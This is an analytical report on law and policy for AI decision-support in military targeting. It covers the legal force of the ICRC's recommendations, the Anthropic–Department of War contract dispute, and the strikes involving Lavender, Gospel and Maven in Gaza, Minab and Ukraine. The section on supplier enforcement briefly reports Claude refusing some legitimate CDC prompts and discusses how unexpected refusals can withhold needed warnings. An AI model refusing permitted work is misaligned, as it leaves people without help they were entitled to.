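The ICRC writes that AI "must never" enter nuclear command and control, although no treaty forbids it. Some of its recommendations for conventional forces restate duties that already bind every army, some depend on how the ICRC interprets the law, and others are advice. An officer whose government has bought software for "any lawful use" needs to know the difference, because such a contract requires her to follow the duties but not the advice.

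### "Must" and "should" in the ICRC's recommendations

The annex to the ICRC's April 2025 submission contains sixteen recommendations. Six use "must". Nine, including all those on screens, data, testing and training, use only "should". In the remaining one, the ICRC writes that states "need to" develop suitable doctrine and procedures.

The ICRC's choice of "must" or "should" does not always show whether the law requires something. The ICRC says armed forces "must not" feed AI-generated target profiles into weapons that attack people autonomously, but the ban it wants on such weapons does not exist yet. It also says that detaining authorities "must" keep direct contact with detainees in the main text of its submission, but only that they "should" in the annex.

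| Proposal | ICRC's wording | Legal force today |
|---|---|---|
| Assess all reasonably available information before an attack | must | Follows closely from the duty to verify targets |
| Never rely on an output alone for a legal assessment | must not | A persuasive interpretation of the same duty |
| Preserve human judgement in decisions that endanger life or liberty | must | An interpretation that some states dispute |
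| Review tools that form part of a weapon system | must | Binding on parties to Additional Protocol I, under Article 36 |
| Review all other tools used in decisions on force or detention | should consider | Advice |
| Explainable screens, representative data, realistic tests, training | should | Advice, though ignoring it can lead to a violation |
| Slow down at some points | should consider | Binding only where waiting is a feasible precaution |
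| No direct feed into autonomous weapons that attack people | must not | Depends on a ban that states haven't adopted |

The duty to verify targets applies most widely. Most lawyers consider it customary law, so it binds states that have not joined Additional Protocol I and armed groups that never signed any treaty.

Human judgement is the most contested item. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), describes the argument in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that IHL implicitly requires human control and judgement. The United States replied that human control and judgement are useful guidance on how to comply with the law, but not legal requirements.

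The same disagreement matters for decision support. Suppose an officer approves a hundred targets recommended by a system without reading them, and all of them turn out to be military. On the ICRC's view she has broken the law because she made no judgement of her own, while on the American view she has broken it only if she neglected a feasible precaution. The two views will usually lead to the same result, since someone who approves outputs without reading them has rarely done everything feasible to verify them.

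Advice can also create a legal duty once an army follows it, because users with better tools are held to a higher legal standard. International humanitarian law does not require a system to link the label "military truck" to the camera frame it was based on, but an analyst who has that link and time to open it probably has to check the frame.

IHL binds the parties to a conflict and the people who fight for them. It doesn't regulate how a software company designs a screen. Companies have to follow the ICRC's design recommendations only if a buyer's contract or a statute requires it.

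### National and alliance policies

Several governments have promised some understanding and human judgement, usually qualified as "appropriate". The US Defense Department's 2020 principles call for "relevant personnel" to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology. Its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive, like the US policy on legal review, covers only weapon systems.

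Britain's 2022 policy comes closest to the ICRC's position on understanding, because it covers outputs as well as systems. Both "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and designers must build in ways to achieve this. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added a directive that its staff and projects must follow. NATO's members agreed in 2021 that their AI applications would be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and kept the principle when they revised their strategy in 2024.

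In its 2021 position paper on military AI, China asks states to keep weapon systems under human control and to make sure people can stop them at any time. The paper concentrates on weapons and doesn't set out what users of decision-support systems should be able to understand or reject.

An army could claim that a one-hour briefing gave its analysts an "appropriate" understanding. The ICRC is more specific and wants users to see how inputs led to the output and how old the data are. The American and NATO principles call for people to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. That is cruder than letting an analyst reject one label and keep using the tool, and neither set of principles guarantees analysts time to check the output.

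American policy has since moved towards fewer restrictions on purchased AI. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The instruction appeared under a heading that rejected "Utopian Idealism" in responsible AI. The clause limits what suppliers may forbid, but it does not change the law on attack or make the ICRC's recommendations binding.

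### Declarations, summits and UN resolutions

The widest agreement dates from 2019, when the states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons accepted by consensus that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. Their reason, quoted by Bruun and colleagues, was that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The agreement does not cover what the person responsible must know before a strike.

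In November 2023 the United States issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. Under the declaration, states should train users well enough to make "context-informed judgments" and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding and has no equivalent of the ICRC's rule against relying on an AI output alone.

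The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both supported the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states, but not China, endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024. Under the blueprint, personnel should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" AI outputs. "Trust" is an odd goal to include, because people in the experiments readily followed wrong advice. The blueprint would be closer to the ICRC's position if the goal were for users to be able to tell when not to trust an output.

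Support then fell at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. The United States and China did not endorse it.

The first summit had also commissioned recommendations from the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which Bruun and colleagues describe as an independent body. The Dutch foreign ministry set it up, according to the commission's September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*. South Korea launched the report at a Security Council debate. The commission can only advise governments and others who deal with military AI.

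In December 2025, 167 states voted for General Assembly resolution 80/58 on military AI. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against, and five states abstained. The resolution's main operative decision was to "convene informal exchanges in Geneva", which took place in June 2026. It therefore gave states a place to discuss decision support but imposed no new duty on users or developers.

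The United Nations Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), which preceded the resolution, summarises states' submissions "without prejudice to their individual positions". According to Bruun and colleagues, states asked for explainability and traceability, and listed AI that directly supports combat among eleven priorities for further talks. Only 31 states submitted views, compared with 73 for a similar report on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Many governments may not yet have a position on decision support.

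### Objections to new rules

Bruun and colleagues report that some states in the talks on autonomous weapons argued that existing law is enough and preferred to go on clarifying how IHL applies. They have a point, because an army that did everything feasible to verify each target would already be doing much of what the ICRC asks. But states disagree about whether existing law requires human judgement at all, so agreeing to follow it can't settle the matter.

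Another fair objection is that the wording is vague. India and Israel had reservations about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", including whether it would apply to design, deployment and use alike. A useful rule would have to state who must judge what, and when.

Some states also object to the forum because they worry that summits outside the UN fragment the discussion and undermine talks that include all states. The United States objects to international regulation more generally. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

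The ICRC has asked for less on decision support than these opponents seem to fear. It told the Security Council that month that states "must" conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons, but only urged them to take a human-centred approach to military AI and hold structured discussions. Its April submission leaves open whether further measures should be legal instruments, operational guidance or policy. A government that opposes any new treaty could still adopt nearly all sixteen recommendations as orders to its own forces.

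### The dispute over Anthropic's terms of use

A software supplier can use its contract with an army to restrict how the army uses the software. In 2026 such restrictions led to a legal fight between the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts. Since March 2025 the department had used versions of Claude made for national security work. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

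The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in either of the forbidden uses, according to WFMD, a local radio station. These were mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore mostly about who could rule a use out. Hegseth objected to suppliers holding a "veto power" over the military. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

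Amodei's point about reliability resembles the ICRC's advice to use a system only for tasks on which it has passed rigorous tests. The ICRC words this as a recommendation ("should"), not a legal requirement, so a clause permitting "all lawful uses" doesn't require users to follow it.

The department's strongest practical objection was to how it would obtain exceptions. Under Secretary Emil Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed one. No commander would want to depend on reaching a supplier by phone during an attack. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

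On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designations followed in early March under two statutes, so the case went to two courts.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government on 27 August. The statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic didn't meet this definition, that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company due process. She also noted that the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract,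 saying "we are very close here". She accepted that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation, under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, while the case continued, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. On 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

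The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The rulings conflict partly because the statutes differ, since the Washington majority didn't think its statute required a bad motive. The judges also disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while the Washington majority rejected that claim, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

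For now the department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it for department work, but the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and on 18 November the administration urged the full appeals court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

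### How much a supplier can enforce

In practice, Anthropic could do little to enforce its terms, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called "a purely contractual limit". The company couldn't read the department's prompts, so if an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, it would probably have learned of this from news reports. It also couldn't alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

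A company can also build limits into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. The majority in Washington relied on this, noting Anthropic's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude. The two descriptions are compatible, because a model may refuse a request due to its training even when nobody at the company is watching. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

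A model's refusals are a poor substitute for a rule on military use. A model that sees only a few lines of text often can't tell whether a list of coordinates is for an attack or an evacuation. An unexpected refusal could also remove a warning about civilians when a commander needs it. The department can test each new version before approving it, and those tests should cover what the model refuses to do.

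Suppliers' terms of use would not affect most targeting software, even if everyone obeyed them. Neither of Anthropic's two remaining limits covers a tool that ranks trucks as targets for a person to approve, or requires that person to check a second source. A buyer who dislikes the terms can also use another supplier. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Terms of use would restrain an army much more if all the leading suppliers insisted on the same ones, but competition authorities might object, and so might voters who never chose those companies to set military policy.

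### Commanders, courts, legislatures and export authorities

Commanders can enforce the recommendations most quickly. If a general orders every unit to confirm with a second source that a truck is a target, the ICRC's advice becomes binding on those units the same day, and a superior does not have to prove a war crime to discipline an analyst who ignores the order. But the same general can withdraw the order when there are too few targets.

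Criminal courts deal with a much narrower set of cases. The International Criminal Court can try someone for intentionally attacking civilians, though the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are not members. An analyst who believed a false "military truck" label has probably not committed that crime, even if she was careless. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that recklessness could be enough, which might cover an officer who knowingly approves hundreds of outputs without reading them.

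Victims rarely succeed in national courts. American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, and its owners sued, denying any link to terrorism. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because it considered the decision to attack a political question. The same court has now ruled on the merits of a supplier's complaint about its contract. Companies that sell targeting software may therefore find it easier to get a hearing in American courts than people whose property the military destroys.

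Legislatures could turn the recommendations into law for their own forces, or refuse to fund tools that fail a test with users. So far they have mostly left the military out. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems built exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, senators have proposed a bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA. That would help with review after use, though suppliers can only report incidents they know about.

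Export authorities can act before anyone uses the software. The *Working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025) argues that states must not transfer arms if there is a risk that the recipient will use them to violate IHL, and must take practical measures to reduce such risks. A recognition tool inside a missile system clearly raises the question of whether such a risk exists. The Arms Trade Treaty's list of weapons doesn't mention separate software, but many national export lists cover software designed for military use. A general-purpose language model may fall outside both the treaty and these lists.

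The ICRC also criticises export licences that last for years without a review. These are a particular problem for software because, if a supplier updates a tool every week, a five-year licence covers about 260 versions, of which the licensing authority has examined only one. The authority could instead require a new application whenever an update changes what the tool does, and make the buyer agree to report any civilian vehicles that the tool labels as military.

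## What recent wars show about the limits of these measures

Civilians can die in an attack planned with AI for four main reasons. The software may produce a wrong output. A hurried user may approve an output that a proper check would have stopped. An army's targeting policy may allow commanders to knowingly accept many civilian deaths for each target. Or commanders may attack people or places they know to be civilian. Better screens, data and checks can do a lot to prevent wrong outputs and hurried approvals, but very little to prevent deaths caused by a permissive policy or a deliberate crime.

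Evidence about real attacks is incomplete and often comes from unnamed officials. For some attacks in Gaza and Iran, it is still enough to tell which of the ICRC's proposed measures the attacker had in place and whether a missing one might have saved lives. Much less is public about Ukraine.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's Gospel tool, called Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to examine as possible targets, while Lavender concerns people. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham gave the first detailed account of Lavender in *‘Lavender’* (2024). Intelligence officers who had used the tool in the war that began in October 2023 told him that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks. The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) says it is completely false that its tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them to break the law. It last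 updated this statement in October 2026.

| Question | Abraham's sources | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender produce? | A list of suspected militants, at one point as many as 37,000 people | A database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of confirmed fighters |
| Who checks a name? | An officer, often for about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target is male | An analyst examines the evidence independently, and an authorised officer approves |
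| How often is it wrong? | In about 10% of cases | Gives no rate, but says the tools reduce errors |
| How many civilian deaths may an attack cause? | 15 or 20 for a junior member of Hamas, as many as 100 for a commander | Commanders assess each strike individually, never by category |

The IDF's written rules closely resemble the ICRC's advice. Analysts may not rely solely on a suggestion from Gospel, and they must examine the sources behind it. If Abraham's sources are right, an army can have such rules and still approve a name in 20 seconds. The IDF's statement gives the regulations, but not how long analysts took or how many suggestions they rejected. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between units or between the first weeks and later months, but the two sides also disagree about the rules themselves. Abraham's sources said officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence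 at that time.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. It also cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call the tools only "a very preliminary" part of the process. That would be reassuring if someone later rechecked whether the person was a fighter, but a planner who chooses a bomb for a house usually takes the identity of the man inside as given.

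If a 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them would be marked wrongly. According to Abraham's sources, staff estimated the rate by checking a sample of several hundred names by hand. They counted a name as correct if they agreed that the person belonged to an armed group, so the rate would not reflect any mistake in how the army defined membership.

Checking only that a target is male would catch very few mistakes. If nine in ten of the wrongly marked people were men, the check would miss 90% of the errors. A proper check would have taken much longer, but it was possible. One officer who spends 20 seconds on each name can go through 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At 20 minutes each, that becomes about 1,540 shifts, which 50 officers could complete in a month. Most people on such a list pose no threat in the next hour, so the army could have waited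 for the longer check.

Even correct outputs can increase harm to civilians. According to The Conversation's summary, Abraham's sources described a third tool, Where's Daddy?, which told the military when a marked man had returned home, often to his family. If the alert is right, the attack kills the man and probably his children too. The alert can also be wrong, because people lend and sell phones. Human Rights Watch's (2024) questions and answers on Israel's digital tools address whether phone location data alone are accurate enough for such strikes. An analyst who challenges the alert may discover that the man is elsewhere, but the challenge won't show that bombing family homes is a bad policy.

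A hypothetical example shows how much the policy matters. Suppose an army separately attacks 1,000 people, 100 of whom are civilians it has misidentified, and each attack kills an average of five bystanders. The attacks kill 5,100 civilians. Perfect identification would prevent 100 attacks and save 600 civilians. If the army instead kept the same faulty list but waited until most bystanders had left, reducing the average to one, it would save 4,000.

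The figures of 15, 20 and 100 for Gaza are the numbers of deaths that commanders could reportedly accept in an attack. Nobody outside the military knows how many deaths the attacks caused on average. If commanders did apply a fixed allowance to every junior fighter, that would be hard to reconcile with the proportionality rule, which requires a judgement about each attack. An interface could remind commanders of this requirement, but only a superior, a court or a government could make them follow a stricter rule.

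### Lower error rates and more errors

The IDF may be right that its tools make a mistake less likely in each case, but the total number of mistakes can still rise as they produce more recommendations. An analyst who receives 10 recommendations a day, 10% of them wrong, gets one wrong recommendation. If a better tool gives her 100 a day and 5% are wrong, she gets five. To keep the number at one, the better tool would have to be wrong only 1% of the time.

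She also has less time for each recommendation, 4.8 minutes instead of 48 in an eight-hour shift. Suppose she catches 80% of the wrong ones when she has 48 minutes, but only 20% when she has 4.8. She would then approve one wrong recommendation every five days with the old tool and four a day with the new one, twenty times as many, even though the new tool is wrong half as often.

Supporters could reply that the army would have attacked 100 targets a day anyway. At the old error rate, ten of those targets would have been wrong, so the new tool would prevent five mistakes a day. The effect on civilians depends largely on whether the tool leads to more attacks or only improves the choice of targets.

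AI targeting probably led to more attacks in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that it used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its AI system could produce 100 a day. An air force with only 50 targets would run out within days. The Conversation cites a former intelligence officer who called the system, Gospel, "a mass assassination factory". That is one person's opinion, but Kochavi boasted about the same increase in output.

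Better software cannot settle how many targets an army should attack. A commander can limit the number to what the staff can check, as the ICRC's idea of human speed implies. If the government has ordered as many strikes as possible, that limit is likely to be the first safeguard dropped.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report that draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Iranian authorities gave a higher figure of at least 175, as Human Rights Watch noted.

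The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the main US intelligence database still classified the site as military. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

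Targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. This account is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image. The images staff used may have been older than reported, or staff may have seen the buildings without recognising them as a school.

Staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Planners used to need hours to prepare such target lists, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. The officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or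 for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

#### What is confirmed

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has confirmed that AI helped his staff process information during the campaign. He said humans made the final decision on what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported that Maven generated hundreds of the coordinates and used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. Neither of the two prohibitions Anthropic kept in its terms would have covered that work.

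The link between AI and the deaths at the school is less certain because it rests on officials who spoke anonymously. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike. The officials' account is detailed and plausible, and describes people who trusted software to check something it did not check. No public evidence shows that a recognition tool mistook the school for a barracks, or that AI chose the target without human approval.

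Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials, by contrast, blamed the people who compile target lists for missing the changes at the site. They are right that people created the wrong entry and failed to correct it. But an army can make that mistake and also rely too much on software, which makes the mistake more dangerous if it moves an old entry from a database to a strike list in minutes.

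#### Which measures might have saved the school

Human approval, the measure governments promise most often, was in place at Minab and did not prevent the strike. Several other measures were missing or incomplete.

| Measure | What happened | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the age of the data | Public accounts do not say what dates Maven displayed | Probably, if an old date had blocked approval |
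| Cross-checking with other sources | Newer images, the school's website and the 2019 note all existed | Very probably |
| Teaching users the tool's limits | Some staff expected Maven to flag old information | Probably, if they had then checked the dates themselves |
| Review by civilian-harm specialists | None reviewed the site | Possibly |
| Explaining how the algorithm works | Unknown | Hardly, because the wrong fact was in the input |

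The cross-check would have taken little work. A school stays in one place, and the site had been on a list for years. If an analyst needs half an hour to look at a recent image and search the internet, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or about three days' work for 21 people. Even a government determined to surprise Iran could have had this done before the first missile launch, since looking at satellite images would not have revealed the plan.

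No public account establishes that Maven drafted a legal justification for targeting the school. If it did, the draft would have started from the same wrong classification and repeated it in fluent legal language, so it would not have counted as a second source.

Specialists did not review this site because of decisions made above the level of any user. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Commanders had also decided not to involve the unit in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. The officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about this site, but specialists who map the civilians around a target would have had a reason to check what was next to the base.

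Albergotti's sources thought AI could have prevented the strike by comparing old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. They said staff normally request such a comparison only after someone notices something odd, so running it on every target would be better. Suppose 5 of 1,000 listed sites have become civilian since the last review. If an automatic check flags four of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 995, analysts have about 104 sites to examine instead of 1,000. The check still misses one civilian site, so it cannot replace the analysts' own search.

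General-purpose AI models may be much worse at this than Albergotti's sources assumed. The testing company Vals gave several models satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separates the school from the base, and asked them to mark military targets, sometimes exactly three. Claude Opus 5.5, which did worst, marked the school in 69% of trials, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). Checking whether a listed site is still military is a different task, and a model told to look for signs of a school might do better. The experiment doesn't establish that Claude played any part in the attack, but it is a good reason not to let an untested model clear a target.

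#### Haste as a policy

The hurry at Minab came from an order rather than an approaching missile. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Staff told to prepare 1,000 targets by a fixed date can slow down for one doubtful site, but not for all of them. A better display might have led staff to doubt the school, but if too many sites were doubtful, a commander would still have had to accept a shorter list.

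In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target before the school strike, a failure that "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack. The mission reached the same conclusion about another strike on the same day as the school strike, which scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd and killed 22 people. The mission is not a court, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the school strike.

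Public reports do not connect AI to the deaths in Lamerd. If the main problem there was a weapon that spread pellets over a neighbourhood, better target recognition would not have protected the people who lived there. A program that models weapon effects might have protected them by warning the planners, but only if the planners had then chosen another weapon.

### Ukraine and deliberate attacks

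Ukraine's forces use many targeting programs, but little is public about how well they work. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, reviewed the information available by September 2024. Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, had claimed that his company's software was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. Kropyva, an app that 90–95% of Ukrainian gunners reportedly use, lets scouts enter a target's coordinates on a tablet, then sends the coordinates to the nearest artillery battery and does the ballistic calculations. Nadibaidze and colleagues could not tell whether some programs, such as the artillery system GIS Arta, contain AI or only conventional software. They found even less information about Russia's systems.

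With an app like Kropyva, the main danger to civilians is probably that the scout has misidentified the target or typed a wrong digit. Explaining the ballistic formula would not reveal either mistake, but a second observer might. Public accounts don't record how often crews get a second observation, so outsiders can't judge whether a crew had one when a shell hit the wrong house.

Faster processing could give crews more time to check the software's outputs. A Ukrainian minister claimed that another system, Griselda, takes 28 seconds to process a piece of information from satellites, drones, social networks or hacked databases and deliver it to its user. Commanders decide whether crews use the time saved to take a second look or to fire at more targets.

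Ukrainian developers are fairly frank about the limits of automatic target recognition. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that the software finds less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Missing a tank does not by itself harm civilians. A crew that knows the software misses so many targets also has to keep looking for itself, which may keep it from relying on the software too much.

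Some of the worst harm in Ukraine came from attacks that no check on AI outputs would have prevented. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians, including the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, over missile strikes on the electricity grid. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the four were responsible for directing attacks at civilian objects. A more accurate recognition tool will help an attacker who wants to destroy civilian power stations to hit them.

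The same applies to Israel's strike on Evin prison in Tehran in June 2025. Daily Maverick reported that the UN mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that Israel had intentionally attacked a civilian object, killing 80 people. No link to AI has come to light. If those who ordered the strike already knew what the building was, as the mission believes, an on-screen explanation would have been useless.

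The ICRC's measures might still deter a few deliberate crimes, because a log of what the system displayed can later prove that a commander saw the word "school" or "prison" before he approved the attack. But the attacker's own army keeps the log and can delete it.

### Evidence that the tools reduce harm

Armed forces and suppliers say that decision support protects civilians, but they have published very little that would let anyone check. The IDF claims fewer errors but gives no figures. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, but gave no details, so these could have ranged from a school wrongly listed as a target to a misspelt place name.

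A tool that tracks whether civilians have left an area could also save lives. Human Rights Watch examined a system Israel has used to monitor evacuation in Gaza, in the same publication as Lavender. Such a system depends heavily on its data. If it counts mobile phones and 40% have flat batteries after a power cut, it will show that 40% of the people have left even if nobody has moved. An army that trusted the count would greatly underestimate how many people its bombs would kill.

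Clearing landmines, which Nadibaidze and colleagues list among the uses of Palantir's software in Ukraine, is a more convincing example. Deminers can measure the software's errors by searching the fields it marks, without attacking anyone. The benefit to civilians may be large, but it is no evidence of how well the same company's software performs in choosing targets.

The United States has also used Maven at a slower pace. In February 2024 it helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's technology chief, Schuyler Moore, said that this followed 12 months of digital exercises and that people double-checked the recommendations. That is much closer to what the ICRC recommends than 1,000 targets in a day. Without a published count of civilian deaths in those strikes, there is no way to know whether the exercises and checks prevented mistakes.

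People make terrible mistakes without AI too. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military misidentified its target. A fair test would therefore compare the AI tool with the analysts it replaces, on the same kind of target. The public figures are too vague for that comparison. The head of the US agency that supplies Maven's recognition models claimed in 2024 that the models matched or exceeded human performance. Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reported that Maven was roughly 60% accurate at identifying objects. Both claims could be true if they refer to different objects and weather, and neither covers civilian deaths.

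### Why outsiders can rarely measure the effect

Nadibaidze and colleagues write that identifying what a decision-support system contributed to a particular attack is difficult without privileged access. Investigators can establish that a building was a school, often from photographs and witnesses, but the bomb damage does not show whether software suggested the target. Only the attacker knows what appeared on the analyst's screen. Almost everything known about Maven at Minab comes from officials who decided to talk.

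Lives saved are even harder to count. If an analyst sees a warning and cancels a strike, the people it would have hit never learn of it, and the army has usually classified the record. Critics will therefore underestimate any benefit if they count only the strikes that went wrong, while an army will exaggerate it by mentioning only the ones it cancelled.

Comparing one war with another does not solve the problem, because too much else changes at the same time. Suppose an army's strikes killed an average of two civilians per strike before it bought a tool and three afterwards. The tool may have caused the increase, or it may have prevented a larger one. If commanders also raised the number of deaths they would accept, or the fighting moved from desert to city, the average might have risen to four without the tool.

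Armed forces could measure the effect much better themselves. They could compare analysts with and without a tool on real target lists, as they have in exercises, and have a third team investigate every site on which the two groups disagreed and a sample of those on which they agreed. An army could publish how many civilian sites each group had approved without naming any of them. The experiment would show whether the tool helped analysts avoid mistakes. To learn whether the tool also led to more attacks, outsiders would need the number of strikes and the limits on civilian deaths from before and after the army introduced it, which are the figures commanders are least willing to release.
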